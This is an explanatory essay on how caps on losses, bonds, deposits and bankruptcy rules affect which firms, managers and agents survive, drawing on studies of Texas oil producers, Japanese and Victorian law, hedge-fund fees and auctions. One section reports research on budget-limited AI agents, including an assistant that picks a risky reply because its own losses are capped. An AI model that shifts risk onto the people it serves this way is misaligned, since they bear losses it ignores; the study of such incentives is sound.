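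In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring producers to buy a bond, a form of private insurance, against damage that their own assets couldn't cover. From March 2002, each producer had to comply at its next annual license renewal. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers set premiums according to a producer's safety record and ability to pay for environmental damage. The law thus replaced a large future loss, which a producer could escape through bankruptcy, with a cost it had to pay every year.

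Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the law to study how bankruptcy protection had shaped the industry. Large producers already had enough assets to pay for most of the damage they might do, so the law should have affected them much less than small ones. In the years before the law, the smallest fifth of producers each earned less than about $27,000 a year. Boomhower roughly estimates the harm from a single abandoned well, mostly the risk to groundwater, at $120,000.

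Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* reports how many producers that had been active before 1997 left the industry each year. The years run from March to February, so 2002 is the year the requirement took effect.

| Size of producer | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
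| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

More than a quarter of the smallest producers left in one year, while the largest left at about the usual rate. After adjusting for oil prices and other trends, Boomhower estimates that roughly 5 to 7 extra firms per 100 left across the industry as a whole.

Firms that stayed often shrank. Among the smaller four-fifths of producers, output fell by about 5% once the bond requirement applied to them. The estimate is fairly convincing because the state assigns license renewal months and firms can't change them, so Boomhower could compare firms that already needed a bond with similar firms that didn't yet, in the same month. License renewals in the years before and after had no measurable effect on output.

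Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Producers in the smallest three-fifths gave up 15.6% of their leases to other operators that year, compared with 9.0% usually. They gave up 12.8% of their most productive leases, compared with 3.9% usually. Some production stopped, mostly at high-cost sites where the harm may have outweighed the benefit.

After the requirement took effect, violations of the water-protection rules fell by about 23%, and the number of blowouts (uncontrolled escapes from a well) per active drilling rig fell by about 69%. The number of unplugged wells abandoned by departing firms fell from about 16 a month to about three.

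A change in the wider industry could explain these results, so Boomhower also compared Texas with neighboring Louisiana, which had no such law. In this comparison, the estimated effect on departures was slightly larger, at 7.5 percentage points, and the estimated fall in blowouts was 51%. Texas's other rule changes in 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural, such as allowing producers to file for permits electronically.

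### Did the bad firms leave, or did the others improve?

According to the American Economic Association, the producers with the worst environmental records left the market, so better practices account for only part of the fall in violations. A filter should remove such producers, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from their departure and how much from greater care.

If the law drove out 6 extra firms in every 100, a rough calculation suggests that those firms must have broken the rules between four and five times as often as the average firm for their departure alone to cut the average violation rate by 23%. They may have done, but it seems more likely that many of the remaining firms also became more careful. The insurers may also have kept out some careless newcomers.

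The figures for abandoned wells are also ambiguous. They count only wells left behind by departing firms, so they show that firms were leaving in a more orderly way. That could be because the bond gave firms a reason to plug their wells, or because the most irresponsible firms had already gone. For blowouts, Boomhower couldn't reliably match many of the records to individual companies and had to use statewide totals.

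In practice, insurance premiums both deter bad decisions and remove bad decision-makers. A firm with a bad record faces a higher premium, and it can either improve its record or leave the market. Insurers' expectations also drove firms out before those firms had caused a disaster large enough to ruin them. This filter does much less damage than one that removes firms only after a disaster.

The law may also have removed some careful producers. A premium takes a much larger share of revenue from a firm earning $20,000 a year than from one earning millions, and insurers also considered a firm's ability to pay. A small firm could therefore leave because it was poor or had little oil left, even if it had never broken a rule.

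Boomhower's explanation assumes that small producers knew bankruptcy limited what they could lose and took less care as a result. Some were profitable only because of this limit, so they sensibly gave up when they had to pay for the risk. On this reading, the law removed businesses that were imprudent but consistent. It may have removed some confused ones too, but the data don't identify them, and a producer with cyclic preferences could have had a spotless safety record.

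Later work suggests that producers have found ways to avoid this filter. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, find that American oil and gas wells change hands frequently, and that low-revenue wells are especially likely to pass to low-revenue firms. The wells produce similar amounts after the transfer, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. The data come from four states, including Texas, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026). If large firms can sell their worst liabilities to firms that will never pay them, their good records may partly reflect those sales.

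### When harsh losses remove the wrong people

Hammurabi's rule would also require executing a competent builder whose house fell down in an earthquake. Any filter that relies on results removes some people for bad luck, and harsher penalties make those mistakes more harmful.

Suppose 100 capable founders each have a 30% chance of success with any new business, and 100 less capable founders each have a 10% chance. If one failure bars a founder for life, we can expect 30 capable founders and 10 less capable ones to succeed. If everyone can try up to three times, we can expect about 66 capable founders and 27 less capable ones to succeed at least once. Under the second rule, less capable founders make up a slightly larger share of those who succeed (29% rather than 25%), but an additional 36 capable founders succeed. Which rule is better depends on how much the extra failures harm other people.

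Harsh penalties can also discourage people from trying anything new. Gustavo Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011) models this with an agent who works for two periods and can use either a familiar method or an untested one. In a simplified version, the familiar method succeeds half the time. The untested method has a 35% chance of being one that always succeeds; otherwise it always fails. An agent who tries the untested method and returns to the familiar one if it fails can expect 0.35 × 2 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 1.025 successes, slightly more than the 1 expected from using the familiar method twice.

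If the principal dismisses anyone who fails in the first period, the familiar method becomes the better choice for an agent who wants to succeed. It gives the agent 0.75 expected successes, compared with 0.70 for the untested method. Manso found that the best contract for encouraging experiments tolerates early failure, sometimes even rewards it, and pays well for later success. This is very different from endless refills because the agent still has to produce results eventually.

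All the agents in Manso's model have the same ability, so the model is about incentives, but it also has an implication for selection. A principal who dismisses everyone who fails early will remove many of the agents who tried the new method, and newcomers who copy the survivors will then mostly use the old method.

Penalties also affect who starts a business. For example, a capable founder might have a 40% chance of gaining 100 but lose savings and a good job worth 80 by failing. The expected result is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 80 = −8, so this person stays in the job. A less capable founder with a 20% chance of gaining 100 would lose only 10 by failing, so this person expects +12 and goes ahead. If the law caps the loss at 10, the capable founder expects +34 and goes ahead too. In this example the cap raises the average ability of founders, because the old penalty mainly deterred people who had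 something to lose.

### Japan's bankruptcy reform

Something like this seems to have happened in Japan, where bankruptcy law had served mainly to punish poor managers and recover debts. In 2003, a reform allowed executives to keep their jobs and reorganize their failed firms. In *Failure Is an Option* (2017), Robert Eberhart, Chuck Eesley and Kathleen Eisenhardt compared new firms before and after the reform over a ten-year period.

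*Spurring Successful Entrepreneurship by Bringing Down 'Failure Barriers'*, from the Stanford Technology Ventures Program, reports that "elite founders" started firms at more than twice their previous rate after the reform. The term refers to people over 40 who had graduated from one of Japan's top universities. Firms launched a year after the reform grew 44% faster than firms of a similar age from before it. Elite founders also became more likely to go bankrupt.

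The rise in bankruptcies shows that softer penalties needn't keep bad firms alive. A founder who faces disgrace if the firm fails may keep it going for years, whereas one who faces a milder penalty can close it and start something better. The Stanford researchers suggest that some elite founders did this, and even used the failed firm's assets to strengthen the new one. The reform reduced the penalty for founders, but it may have filtered out bad firms faster.

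The study is limited as evidence about selection because it compares one country before and after a single reform, and Japan's economy was also recovering from a long slump around that time. A prestigious degree is only a rough sign of good judgment, and fast growth isn't proof of prudence, since a firm can grow quickly by taking risks that fall on others. Still, the more successful new firms came disproportionately from the people the old law had most discouraged, as the entry argument predicts.

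### Cheaper limited liability in Victorian Britain

British politicians argued over a similar question in the 1850s. Opponents of limited liability believed that business worked better if "kept within salutary bounds by dread of loss," in the historian H. A. Shannon's words. A company had generally needed its own act of Parliament to get limited liability, but the Joint-Stock Companies Act of 1856 let it register and pay a fee instead.

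Smart (1996), in *On limited liability and the development of capital markets*, argues that making limited liability cheaper improved the average quality of the firms that used it. The argument depends on lenders being unable to tell safe borrowers from risky ones. Suppose half of limited companies fail and repay nothing. To get back 1 for every 1 lent, a lender must require each company to repay 2 if it succeeds. A company with a 90% chance of success then pays 1.8 on average, while one with a 20% chance pays 0.4. The safe company is subsidizing the risky one, so it would rather borrow with unlimited liability if its owner is rich enough to guarantee the debt.

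In Smart's model, an owner who can afford either kind of borrowing chooses limited liability only if the chance of success is below

π / (1 + B/K)

where π is the average chance of success that lenders expect from limited companies, B is the cost of becoming one and K is the money the project needs. If π is 0.5 and B is a quarter of K, the cutoff is 0.4. If B falls to zero, the cutoff rises to 0.5, and owners with chances between 0.4 and 0.5 switch to limited liability. They are safer than the other rich owners who had already chosen it, but no safer than the average limited company. A rise in the average has to come from owners who can't guarantee a loan themselves. The safest of these had found limited-liability borrowing too expensive to be worthwhile, and a lower cost brings some of them in. Lenders can then charge less, which attracts still safer firms.

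This is a real selection effect, but "quality" here means only the chance that a project succeeds. Smart assumes that every project has the same expected return, with riskier ones paying more when they succeed, so attracting safer firms doesn't mean attracting better decision-makers. Lenders' pessimism can also be self-fulfilling in the model, because if they expect limited companies to fail, they charge so much that only risky firms apply.

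In Smart's data, limited companies were still the riskier group. Of 482 English companies that existed when the law changed, 172 chose limited liability and 310 stayed unlimited. By 1864, 24% of the limited companies had failed, compared with 12% of the unlimited ones. The gap was widest in trade and commerce, at 29% against 4%, while in mining the unlimited companies failed more often. After Smart allowed for the companies' age and finances, the difference was statistically clear only in trade and commerce.

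These figures are consistent with the model's prediction that riskier firms will prefer limited liability. But they don't test its main claim, because that would require comparing limited companies before and after the fee fell. As Smart acknowledges, they also can't show whether risky firms chose limited liability or limited liability made firms riskier.

Companies with limited liability still often failed. Smart cites Shannon's finding that, of about 20,000 companies formed between 1856 and 1883, a third failed within five years and half within ten. But their shareholders kept the wealth they hadn't invested, so an owner who had run one company badly could use that wealth to start another and run it the same way.

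## Which bad policies a cap protects: a worked comparison

An owner who ruins one company and starts another benefits both from a limit on what the old company could lose and from having money left for a new one. These two advantages protect different kinds of bad policy. How much a cap protects a bad policy depends less on the cap's size than on who bears the losses above it, who notices the losses below it, and who provides new money. A small model with invented numbers can illustrate this.

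### A rare, large loss

Suppose agents act in rounds, and a reckless policy earns 3 more per round than a prudent one but has a 1% chance each round of losing 1,000. The expected loss is 10 per round, so an agent that bears all its own losses earns 7 less per round on average with the reckless policy.

Now suppose the agent pays at most 100 of any loss and other people pay the rest. Its own expected loss falls to 1 a round, so the reckless policy now looks better by 2, while other people lose an expected 9. Over 1,000 rounds we would expect about ten large losses. The agent would earn an extra 3,000, pay 1,000 and finish 2,000 ahead, and everyone else would have paid 9,000. (If the cap prevented the rest of the loss instead of passing it on, the reckless policy really would be better by 2.)

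With a cap of 600, the reckless policy would still be worse for the agent by 3 a round, so the cap would only weaken selection against it. At 300, the two policies tie. Below 300, selection favours the reckless policy, because investors who back whichever policy has paid its holders more will back it, and newcomers who copy success will copy it.

In general, if a policy earns an extra g per round and has a chance p of a large loss, it ranks above the safer policy when the agent's losses are capped below g/p, and below it when the cap is higher. The size of the loss doesn't affect this threshold, as long as the loss is bigger than g/p. An agent that pays only the first 100 of any loss would rate the policy just as highly if it risked losing a million.

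*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a pattern that would fit a threshold of this kind. The experiment varied how much private risk unsafe development could carry. Behavior differed little between the two higher levels of risk, but more between those and the lowest level. A model in which strategies spread according to their payoffs reproduced this pattern without a separate rule for each level. Falling behind in the race also pushed participants towards unsafe choices.

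Even without a cap, losses remove reckless agents slowly. Suppose 100 reckless and 100 prudent agents bear all their own losses, and a loss of 1,000 puts an agent out of business. The chance that a reckless agent survives 69 rounds is 0.99⁶⁹, or almost exactly half. By then, the reckless agents together have earned about 15,000 more than prudent agents would have in the same rounds, and have lost about 50,000. But the 50 or so that remain are each 207 ahead of every prudent agent. A principal who promoted the agents with the best records would promote only reckless ones.

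### Small, steady losses

Other policies can do as much damage on average but get no protection from the cap. The four policies compared here each earn 3 more per round than the prudent policy and lose an average of 10 per round. They differ only in how their losses are spread across rounds. The agent again pays at most 100 in any round.

| How the losses arrive | Agent pays per round, on average | Others pay per round, on average | Agent's net result compared with the prudent policy |
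|---|---|---|---|
| 10 every round | 10 | 0 | −7 |
| 100 in one round out of 10 | 10 | 0 | −7 |
| 1,000 in one round out of 100 | 1 | 9 | +2 |
| 10,000 in one round out of 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.9 | +2.9 |

The cap most protects the policy with the rarest and largest losses, which is also the policy whose faults take longest to show up.

At the other extreme, an agent that loses 1 per round to a money pump never loses enough to come near the cap. Without the cap, it does 6 a round better than the reckless agent, but with the cap it does 3 a round worse. If the two compete for the same capital, the cap makes it harder for the exploitable agent to survive.

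The timing of the losses matters here, not the kind of fault that causes them. Suppose a trader meets an agent with cyclic preferences only once in a thousand rounds, but then runs the cycle enough times to take 1,000 from it in that round. The average loss is still 1 per round, but an agent that pays only the first 100 loses an average of 0.1. And some reckless agents lose money steadily, like a driver who speeds every day and pays a small fine every week.

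A cap on total losses, rather than on losses per round, eventually affects an agent that loses money steadily. If the cap is 100 and the pumped agent loses 1 per round, it reaches the cap after 100 rounds. The agent may then have to stop, or someone else may start paying for its mistakes.

### An AI agent with a budget

A budget can similarly limit an AI agent's losses. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) studied agents that must stop when their budget runs out and do not bear any losses beyond it. In one example, an AI assistant gains or loses points depending on how satisfied a person is with each reply, and the person ends the conversation if the points run out. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give a very detailed one.

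| Reply | Possible results | Average result | Average as the assistant counts it with 10 points left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant has 10 points left and one reply to give, so it can lose only 10, however badly the person reacts. The very detailed answer therefore looks best to it, although the moderate answer is better for the person. On these figures, the very detailed answer would look best with any budget below 50 points.

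A heavier penalty has no effect here. If the penalty for the worst result were 1,000 points instead of 100, the assistant would still count only the 10 it had left. Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose raising the reward for a neutral reaction, which only the request for more detail produces. In this example, the reward would have to rise by more than 8. The assistant would then never risk the worst result, but it would give a reply worth 1 to the person when it could have given one worth 7.

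A small budget can also make an agent too cautious, because it would lose its future earnings if it failed, as a bank's owners would. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that agents with small budgets tend to gamble when few rounds remain and play safe when many remain. Agents with large enough budgets choose the option with the best average result.

In one example game, a player starts with $1 and chooses between two coins each round. The silver coin always pays $1. The gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal chance, and the game ends if the player runs out of money. With three rounds to play, starting with gold gives an expected final sum of about $6.88, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver. With ten rounds, silver is the better start.

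Jarne Ornia and colleagues put this game to five language models of the time. All five chose silver in the ten-round game. In the three-round game, the two models without extended reasoning chose silver again, while the three with it chose gold when told to take as long as they needed and silver when told to answer quickly. This was an informal test, and the prompt asked for the highest expected return, so the models that chose gold had worked out the right answer. Still, the result suggests that better reasoning may make an agent with capped losses more reckless.

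### Running out of money

If an agent loses money steadily, a smaller stake just ruins it sooner. With no income, the agent that loses 1 per round runs out of money after 100 rounds if it starts with 100, and after 20 if it starts with 20.

Cutting the stake does not remove the reckless agent any sooner. Suppose the agent pays out its profits each round, so its stake stays the same. Its first large loss arrives after 100 rounds on average and puts it out of business whether the stake is 100 or 20. The smaller stake only raises the amount other people pay, from 900 to 980.

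In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built an economy of language-model agents that bid for the right to take the next step in a task. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and the last agent to act collects any reward for solving the task. Every agent also pays periodic rent, and the system deletes any agent that runs out of money. It then adds variations on the richest agents and corrected versions of the bankrupt ones. The best run started with deliberately limited agents and raised accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 15.9% to 57.0%.

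Qi and colleagues prove that an agent in this economy will eventually go bankrupt if it loses money on average wherever it acts, provided the pattern of payoffs doesn't change over time. The proof doesn't show how long this will take, and it counts only the gains and losses the agent itself bears. If the prudent policy in the earlier example just breaks even, the reckless agent loses an average of 7 a round without a cap and is sure to go bankrupt eventually. If its losses are capped at 100 each, it makes an average profit of 2 a round and may survive forever.

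A profitable agent can also go bankrupt through bad luck. Qi and colleagues show that the chance of this is at most e^(−λW), where W is the agent's starting wealth and λ is a positive number that depends on how its profits vary. Suppose an agent wins 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses 1 on each bet. Its chance of ever going broke is (2/3)^W, which is 67% if it starts with 1, about 13% if it starts with 5, and about 0.03% if it starts with 20. Giving agents very little starting wealth quickly removes those that lose money steadily, but it also removes many profitable ones.

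In the economy that Qi and colleagues built, raising the rent, which should bankrupt agents sooner, lowered average accuracy on the mathematics problems. Making the rewards larger or smaller also lowered it. These changes brought the average down from 43.9% to between 39.0% and 41.8%. The effects were modest, but they suggest that agents can be removed too quickly as well as too slowly.

### Who decides on the refill

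Now suppose the pumped agent has a stake of 20, each month has 20 rounds, and its owner resets the stake to 20 at the start of each month. The agent loses its whole stake every month, but the refills keep it in business. After a year it has cost the owner 240, more than twice what it could have lost with a single stake of 100. Only the owner can now remove it, by refusing to refill the account.

In *The Place of the Soft Budget Constraint Syndrome in Economic Theory*, Kornai (1998) describes the study of soft budget constraints as "a theory of exit," meaning a theory of how organizations end. If outside money can always keep a firm going, we need to ask what its funders gain by continuing to support it.

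Guriev argues in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism* that officials keep funding failing state-owned firms, hoping they will recover, because selling them would mean recognizing the losses and admitting the officials' own failure. This resembles an indebted owner's gamble for resurrection, except that the officials use public money to protect their reputations.

Even a backer with no reputation to protect may keep funding a bad project. Suppose a project costs 100 to start, needs another 50 halfway through, and then returns 120. It loses 30 overall, so nobody should start it. But once the 100 is spent, paying 50 to get 120 is a good deal, so a sensible backer will pay. An agent who benefits from running projects and expects this response will start bad ones. To deter the agent, the backer would have to commit in advance to refusing the extra 50, even though paying it will later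 seem worthwhile.

Other agents can also provide refills. In the economy that Qi and colleagues describe, group members can pass money to each other, so a member that loses money may survive on what its partners earn. Bankruptcy is certain to remove the whole group only if every part of it that could survive loses money in its dealings with outsiders.

In financial markets, wages can replenish the wealth of traders with mistaken beliefs. In standard models where equally patient traders must repay all their debts, those with less accurate beliefs eventually lose almost everything to those with more accurate ones. Similarly, in a 40-round betting market among AI agents in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026), the best-informed agent usually took nearly all the money. But *Speculation and Financial Wealth Distribution under Belief Heterogeneity*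 (Cao, 2014) models traders who can default on a loan and lose only the asset they pledged for it. They keep their wages and can trade again at once, so traders with mistaken beliefs always survive. In Cao's numerical example, banning these loans even made over-optimistic traders richer in the long run, because the ban protected them from their own bets. *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Wealth Distribution and Asset Markets with Risk of Default* (Tsyrennikov) assumes instead that the market permanently excludes anyone who defaults. Lenders then limit loans to amounts that borrowers would rather repay than be excluded, and these limits can be so tight that a trader who loses money can recover fairly quickly and go on speculating. Survivors' wealth may also depend on how many borrowers default. *The Dynamics of Leverage and the Belief Distribution of Wealth* (Datta and Sethi, 2023) finds that wealth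 moves towards optimists when borrowers repay their loans and towards pessimists when many default. The mistaken traders in these models have coherent preferences, so their survival doesn't show that the victims of money pumps would survive too.

### When checking costs more than the cap

An owner can refuse a refill only after noticing that something is wrong, and a low cap can make checking not worthwhile. Suppose an account can lose at most 20 a month, and checking a month's spending properly costs 25, mostly in the owner's time. Even an owner who was certain of losing the whole 20 this month would lose more by checking, so a loss of 15 a month would go unnoticed.

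This assumes that a check protects only one month's money. If one check could stop the leak for good, it would pay for itself within two months, and an owner who knew about the leak would run it, but this owner doesn't know. If the owner expects to use the agent for a year and thinks there is a 5% chance that something is wrong, the expected saving from a check is at most 0.05 × 12 × 20 = 12, which is less than the 25 it costs. Checking would be worthwhile only if the owner thought the chance was above about 10%.

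With a limit of 1,000 a month, the same suspicion would justify a check, because the expected saving could be as high as 600. The owner would be looking for a large loss but would probably find the leak of 15 as well. So a low cap can let a steady loss below it last longer, because the owner has less reason to check. The owner is still better off with the lower cap if it prevents large losses, since a leak of 15 is much less serious than a loss of 1,000.

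Discovery is also more likely when the owner has to approve each refill than when refills are automatic, because the owner then at least learns that the money is gone.

Small losses can also add up across many owners. If the same flaw takes 15 a month from each of 10,000 accounts, the owners together lose 150,000 a month, but none of them loses enough to justify looking for it. A company that can see all the accounts might find the flaw with a single check, but it may have little reason to look if none of the missing money is its own.

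## Telling skilled from unskilled agents when penalties are limited

A company that can see every account still has to judge whether each agent chooses well. Often a principal sees only results, such as a fund's yearly returns, and can't take more from an agent than the agent has put up in advance. Both limits help agents whose losses are large but rare, because these agents look skilled until a loss arrives and then can't cover it.

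### How to fake a good record

Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, describe a fund manager named Oz with no investing skill. Oz opens a fund with $100 million and promises to beat one-year government bonds, which pay 4%, by at least ten percentage points. He then sells 111 contracts, each of which pays its buyer $1 million if some event with a 10% chance happens within the year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. Buyers pay the fair price of $100,000 per contract, so Oz collects about $11 million. He puts all the money into government bonds, which leaves him enough to pay every buyer if he has to.

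Nine times out of ten the event doesn't happen, and the fund grows to about $115.5 million, a return of 15.5%. One time in ten Oz pays out $111 million, and his investors have about $4.5 million left. On average the fund earns little more than the bonds alone would have. But Oz charges the customary fees of 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any return above the bond rate. Over five years he can expect to earn more than $19 million, and there is a 59% chance that the fund never crashes.

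The method can imitate any record. To make a fund grow by a factor x compared with the benchmark, a manager sells enough contracts to multiply it by x with probability 1/x and lose everything otherwise. The average is x × 1/x = 1, so this takes no skill. Showing an extra 5% a year means accepting a chance of ruin of 1 − 1/1.05, or about 4.8%, each year. Foster and Young calculate how likely an imitator is to last:

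| Extra return per year | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

Asking for daily reports instead of yearly ones doesn't help, because the imitator can split the same risk into many smaller bets.

A long record is therefore weaker evidence of skill than it seems. Suppose one manager in ten has the skill to earn an extra 5% every year, and the other nine imitate those returns without it. After ten years, all the skilled managers and 61% of the imitators have perfect records, so a manager with a perfect record has only about a 15% chance of being skilled. A record of higher returns is stronger evidence, since few managers imitating an extra 20% a year last ten years.

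This shows what unskilled managers could do, but not how many do it. Foster and Young cite research by Agarwal and Naik, who found that many equity funds have returns like those from selling insurance against a market crash. Foster and Young point out that this doesn't prove the managers are doing it deliberately.

### Delayed bonuses and clawbacks

Foster and Young conclude in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (2010), the published version of this work, that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers using their returns alone.

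Under a fee scheme that never requires managers to pay anything in, if a skilled manager who earns an extra 3% a year for ten years collects total fees of M, an imitator has a 74% chance of collecting the same amount, and so expects at least 0.74M. The imitator's fund is also worth only 74% as much on average as the skilled manager's, so the imitator's expected fees are at least as high relative to the fund's average value.

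Delaying the bonus gives an imitator's fund more time to crash before the manager is paid, but the imitator still has a good chance of collecting. Suppose the manager of a $100 million fund gets nothing until the tenth year, and then receives 20% of everything earned above the benchmark. If the benchmark doubles over the decade, a manager who fakes an extra 3% a year has a 74% chance of collecting $13.8 million and otherwise collects nothing. A clawback, which makes managers return earlier bonuses after a loss, has much the same effect, because at worst the imitator gives back money that came from the investors.

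Making managers invest in their own funds doesn't solve the problem either. Oz's stake grows about as fast on average as it would in bonds, so the requirement wouldn't deter him if he cares only about his average return. It would deter a manager who dislikes risk, unless they could secretly make offsetting bets elsewhere.

All these schemes fail because the investor can't see how the manager earned the returns. An investor who saw the 111 contracts would know at once that the extra 11.5% was payment for taking on the risk of a rare, large loss. Foster and Young therefore say that delays and clawbacks need to come with transparency about managers' positions and strategies. But transparency is difficult too, because managers can use complicated contracts to hide a risk from whatever measure the investor relies on. Foster and Young warn that if investors can't tell skilled managers from unskilled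 ones, they may stop trusting any of them, as can happen in a used-car market when buyers can't distinguish good cars from bad ones.

### Why a deposit deters every manager or none

A real penalty has to take money the manager already had. Since a ruined manager may have nothing left to take, the investor must collect the money beforehand and keep it somewhere safe. This probably discourages imitators, who expect to lose the money more often, but it also discourages skilled managers, who could have earned more with it elsewhere.

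Lagziel and Lehrer (2016), in *The Tried-Stone Scheme and a Million-Dollar Bet*, give an example with two managers. The skilled one earns 5% for certain. The unskilled one earns 5% with probability 1/1.05 and otherwise loses everything, so the expected gain is zero. Each manager must leave a deposit that earns no interest, and the manager loses the deposit after a loss.

Suppose a skilled and an unskilled manager each manage 100 and receive 0.5% of the fund's final value. The skilled manager's fee is 0.525, and the unskilled manager's is 0.5 on average. A deposit of C costs the skilled manager 0.05C, the return it would have earned if invested. It costs the unskilled manager C/21 on average, because the chance of losing it is one in 21.

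| Deposit | Skilled manager's expected gain | Unskilled manager's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.525 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.275 | 0.262 |
| 10.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | −0.475 | −0.452 |

Both managers want the job when the deposit is below 10.5, and neither wants it when the deposit is higher.

The match at 10.5 isn't a coincidence. Suppose a skilled manager can multiply money by X and earns a fee φ for doing so. The manager will leave a deposit δ only if

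φ > δ(X − 1)

An imitator collects the fee with probability 1/X and loses the deposit otherwise, so the imitator will take part only if

φ/X > δ(1 − 1/X)

Multiplying both sides of the second condition by X gives the first. Faking more skill makes an imitator's ruin more likely, but it also raises what a manager who has that skill gives up by leaving money idle, and the two effects cancel exactly.

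The argument depends heavily on this cost of idle money. If the skilled manager would have kept those savings in a safe account anyway, the deposit costs them nothing. A deposit of 20 would then leave the skilled manager 0.525 ahead and still deter the unskilled one. Lagziel and Lehrer think it would be unrealistic to ignore the cost entirely, but they accept that it may be smaller in practice than their model assumes. Real managers often dislike risk and keep some of their money safe, so ordinary deposits may work better on them than the theory suggests.

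### Pooling the deposits

Lagziel and Lehrer propose letting managers win each other's deposits. Their scheme resembles Warren Buffett's bet that an index fund would beat a selection of hedge funds over ten years, with the stakes going to the winner's chosen charity.

Suppose both managers deposit 20, and the investor sets aside a flat fee of 0.5 for each. The pool then holds 41. If r₁ and r₂ are the final values of each unit the managers invested, the first manager receives

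20.5 × (1 + (r₁ − r₂)/2)

and the second receives the rest. When both earn 5%, each takes 20.5. When the unskilled manager loses everything, the skilled one takes about 31.3 and the unskilled one about 9.7, so roughly 10.8 has moved from one to the other. This happens one time in 21 and is worth about 0.51 on average.

The skilled manager receives a fee of 0.5 and expects to win 0.5125, but loses 1 by leaving 20 idle, for an expected net gain of 0.0125. The unskilled manager receives the same fee but expects to lose 0.5125 to the rival, for an expected net loss of 0.0125. The unskilled manager therefore stays away, and the skilled one receives all 200 to invest and no longer needs to leave a deposit.

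The competition solves the earlier problem because it compensates the skilled manager for the idle money at the unskilled manager's expense. But the deposit must fall within a narrow range, between 19.5 and 20.5 in this example. A smaller deposit attracts both managers, while a larger one makes competing unprofitable for the skilled manager. To choose the right amount, the investor needs to know the average of the best expected returns the two managers can produce, which is hard to know about strangers. Lagziel and Lehrer suggest that managers could bid to set the deposit themselves, though they leave part of the analysis to later work.

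The scheme also requires that neither manager more than double the money in one period, since the formula could otherwise require a manager to pay in more than the pool already holds. The investor can usually meet this condition by choosing a shorter period. Ignoring any return above the limit instead could deter an exceptional manager, who would give up a great deal by leaving money idle and could win only a limited prize. Lagziel and Lehrer give an example with many managers in which the best and the worst stay out and the mediocre ones remain.

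Even pooled deposits cannot always separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Suppose that one of two managers will triple their money and the other will lose everything, and that the skilled manager has a 60% chance of being the winner. The skilled manager collects the prize 1.5 times as often as the unskilled one, but could also have invested the deposit and ended up, on average, with 1.5 times as much money. Both therefore want to compete if the prize is more than three times the deposit, and neither does if it is less. Paying something to the loser makes separation harder, since the unskilled manager loses more often. But if there is any chance that both managers triple their money together, some scheme can keep out only the unskilled one.

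### When the lowest bidder has the least to lose

Principals who can't judge quality often choose on price instead. This can be worse than choosing at random if the agents can avoid paying for their losses.

Calveras, Ganuza and Hauk (2003), in *Wild Bids. Gambling for Resurrection in Procurement Contracts*, model contractors who are equally good at a job but have different amounts of money. Suppose the job will cost 80 or 120 with equal chance. A contractor with plenty of money needs a price of at least 100 to break even. A contractor with only 5 would accept 85. It ends with 10 if the cost is 80, and goes bankrupt and has nothing if the cost is 120, which averages to the 5 it already has. Any contractor with less than 20 is willing to bid as low as 80 plus whatever it has, so the poorest bids lowest and wins.

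At the low price of 85, the sponsor (the party that wants the work done) still pays 100 on average, the same as a sound contractor would have charged. Half the time it pays 85. The other half, it pays the full 120 to get the work finished and recovers only the contractor's 5. The sponsor also bears the delays and legal costs of a bankruptcy.

More competition makes this outcome more likely. If a fifth of contractors are financially weak, the chance that at least one of them bids is 36% with two bidders and 89% with ten. In reality, more bidders may also bring in a more efficient firm, but this can't happen in the model because every firm has the same costs.

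In *High Bids and Broke Winners*, Zheng (2001) uses the same idea to explain a 1996 US auction of radio frequencies. The government let winners pay over ten years at a low interest rate, and bids reached $10.2 billion, almost three times as much per potential customer as in earlier auctions. Many winners then declared bankruptcy, and the government collected almost none of the money.

In Zheng's model, a license is worthless with probability θ, and a winner who defaults loses whatever money it had. An extra dollar of wealth then has two effects on a bidder who needs to borrow. It saves interest at rate r if the license proves valuable, but it is one more dollar to lose if the license is worthless. Wealth makes bidders more cautious when

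(1 − θ)r < θ, or r < θ/(1 − θ)

If licenses are worthless one time in five, the threshold interest rate is 25%. Below that rate the poorest bidder bids the most, and above it richer bidders win, so the seller can partly control which kind of bidder wins. A small interest subsidy can raise the seller's profit by making all bidders compete harder, as long as it doesn't push the rate below the threshold.

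Board (2007), in *Bidding into the Red*, compares first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid, with second-price auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. When bidders have limited liability, second-price auctions produce higher prices and more bankruptcies, probably because bidders don't know in advance what the second-highest bid will be, and this added risk appeals to bidders who can default. In some of Board's examples, switching from a first-price to a second-price auction raised prices by 20% and the probability of bankruptcy by 5%. The seller does better with a first-price auction if bankruptcy destroys most of the assets' value, but with a second-price auction if the losing bidders will buy the assets after a bankruptcy.

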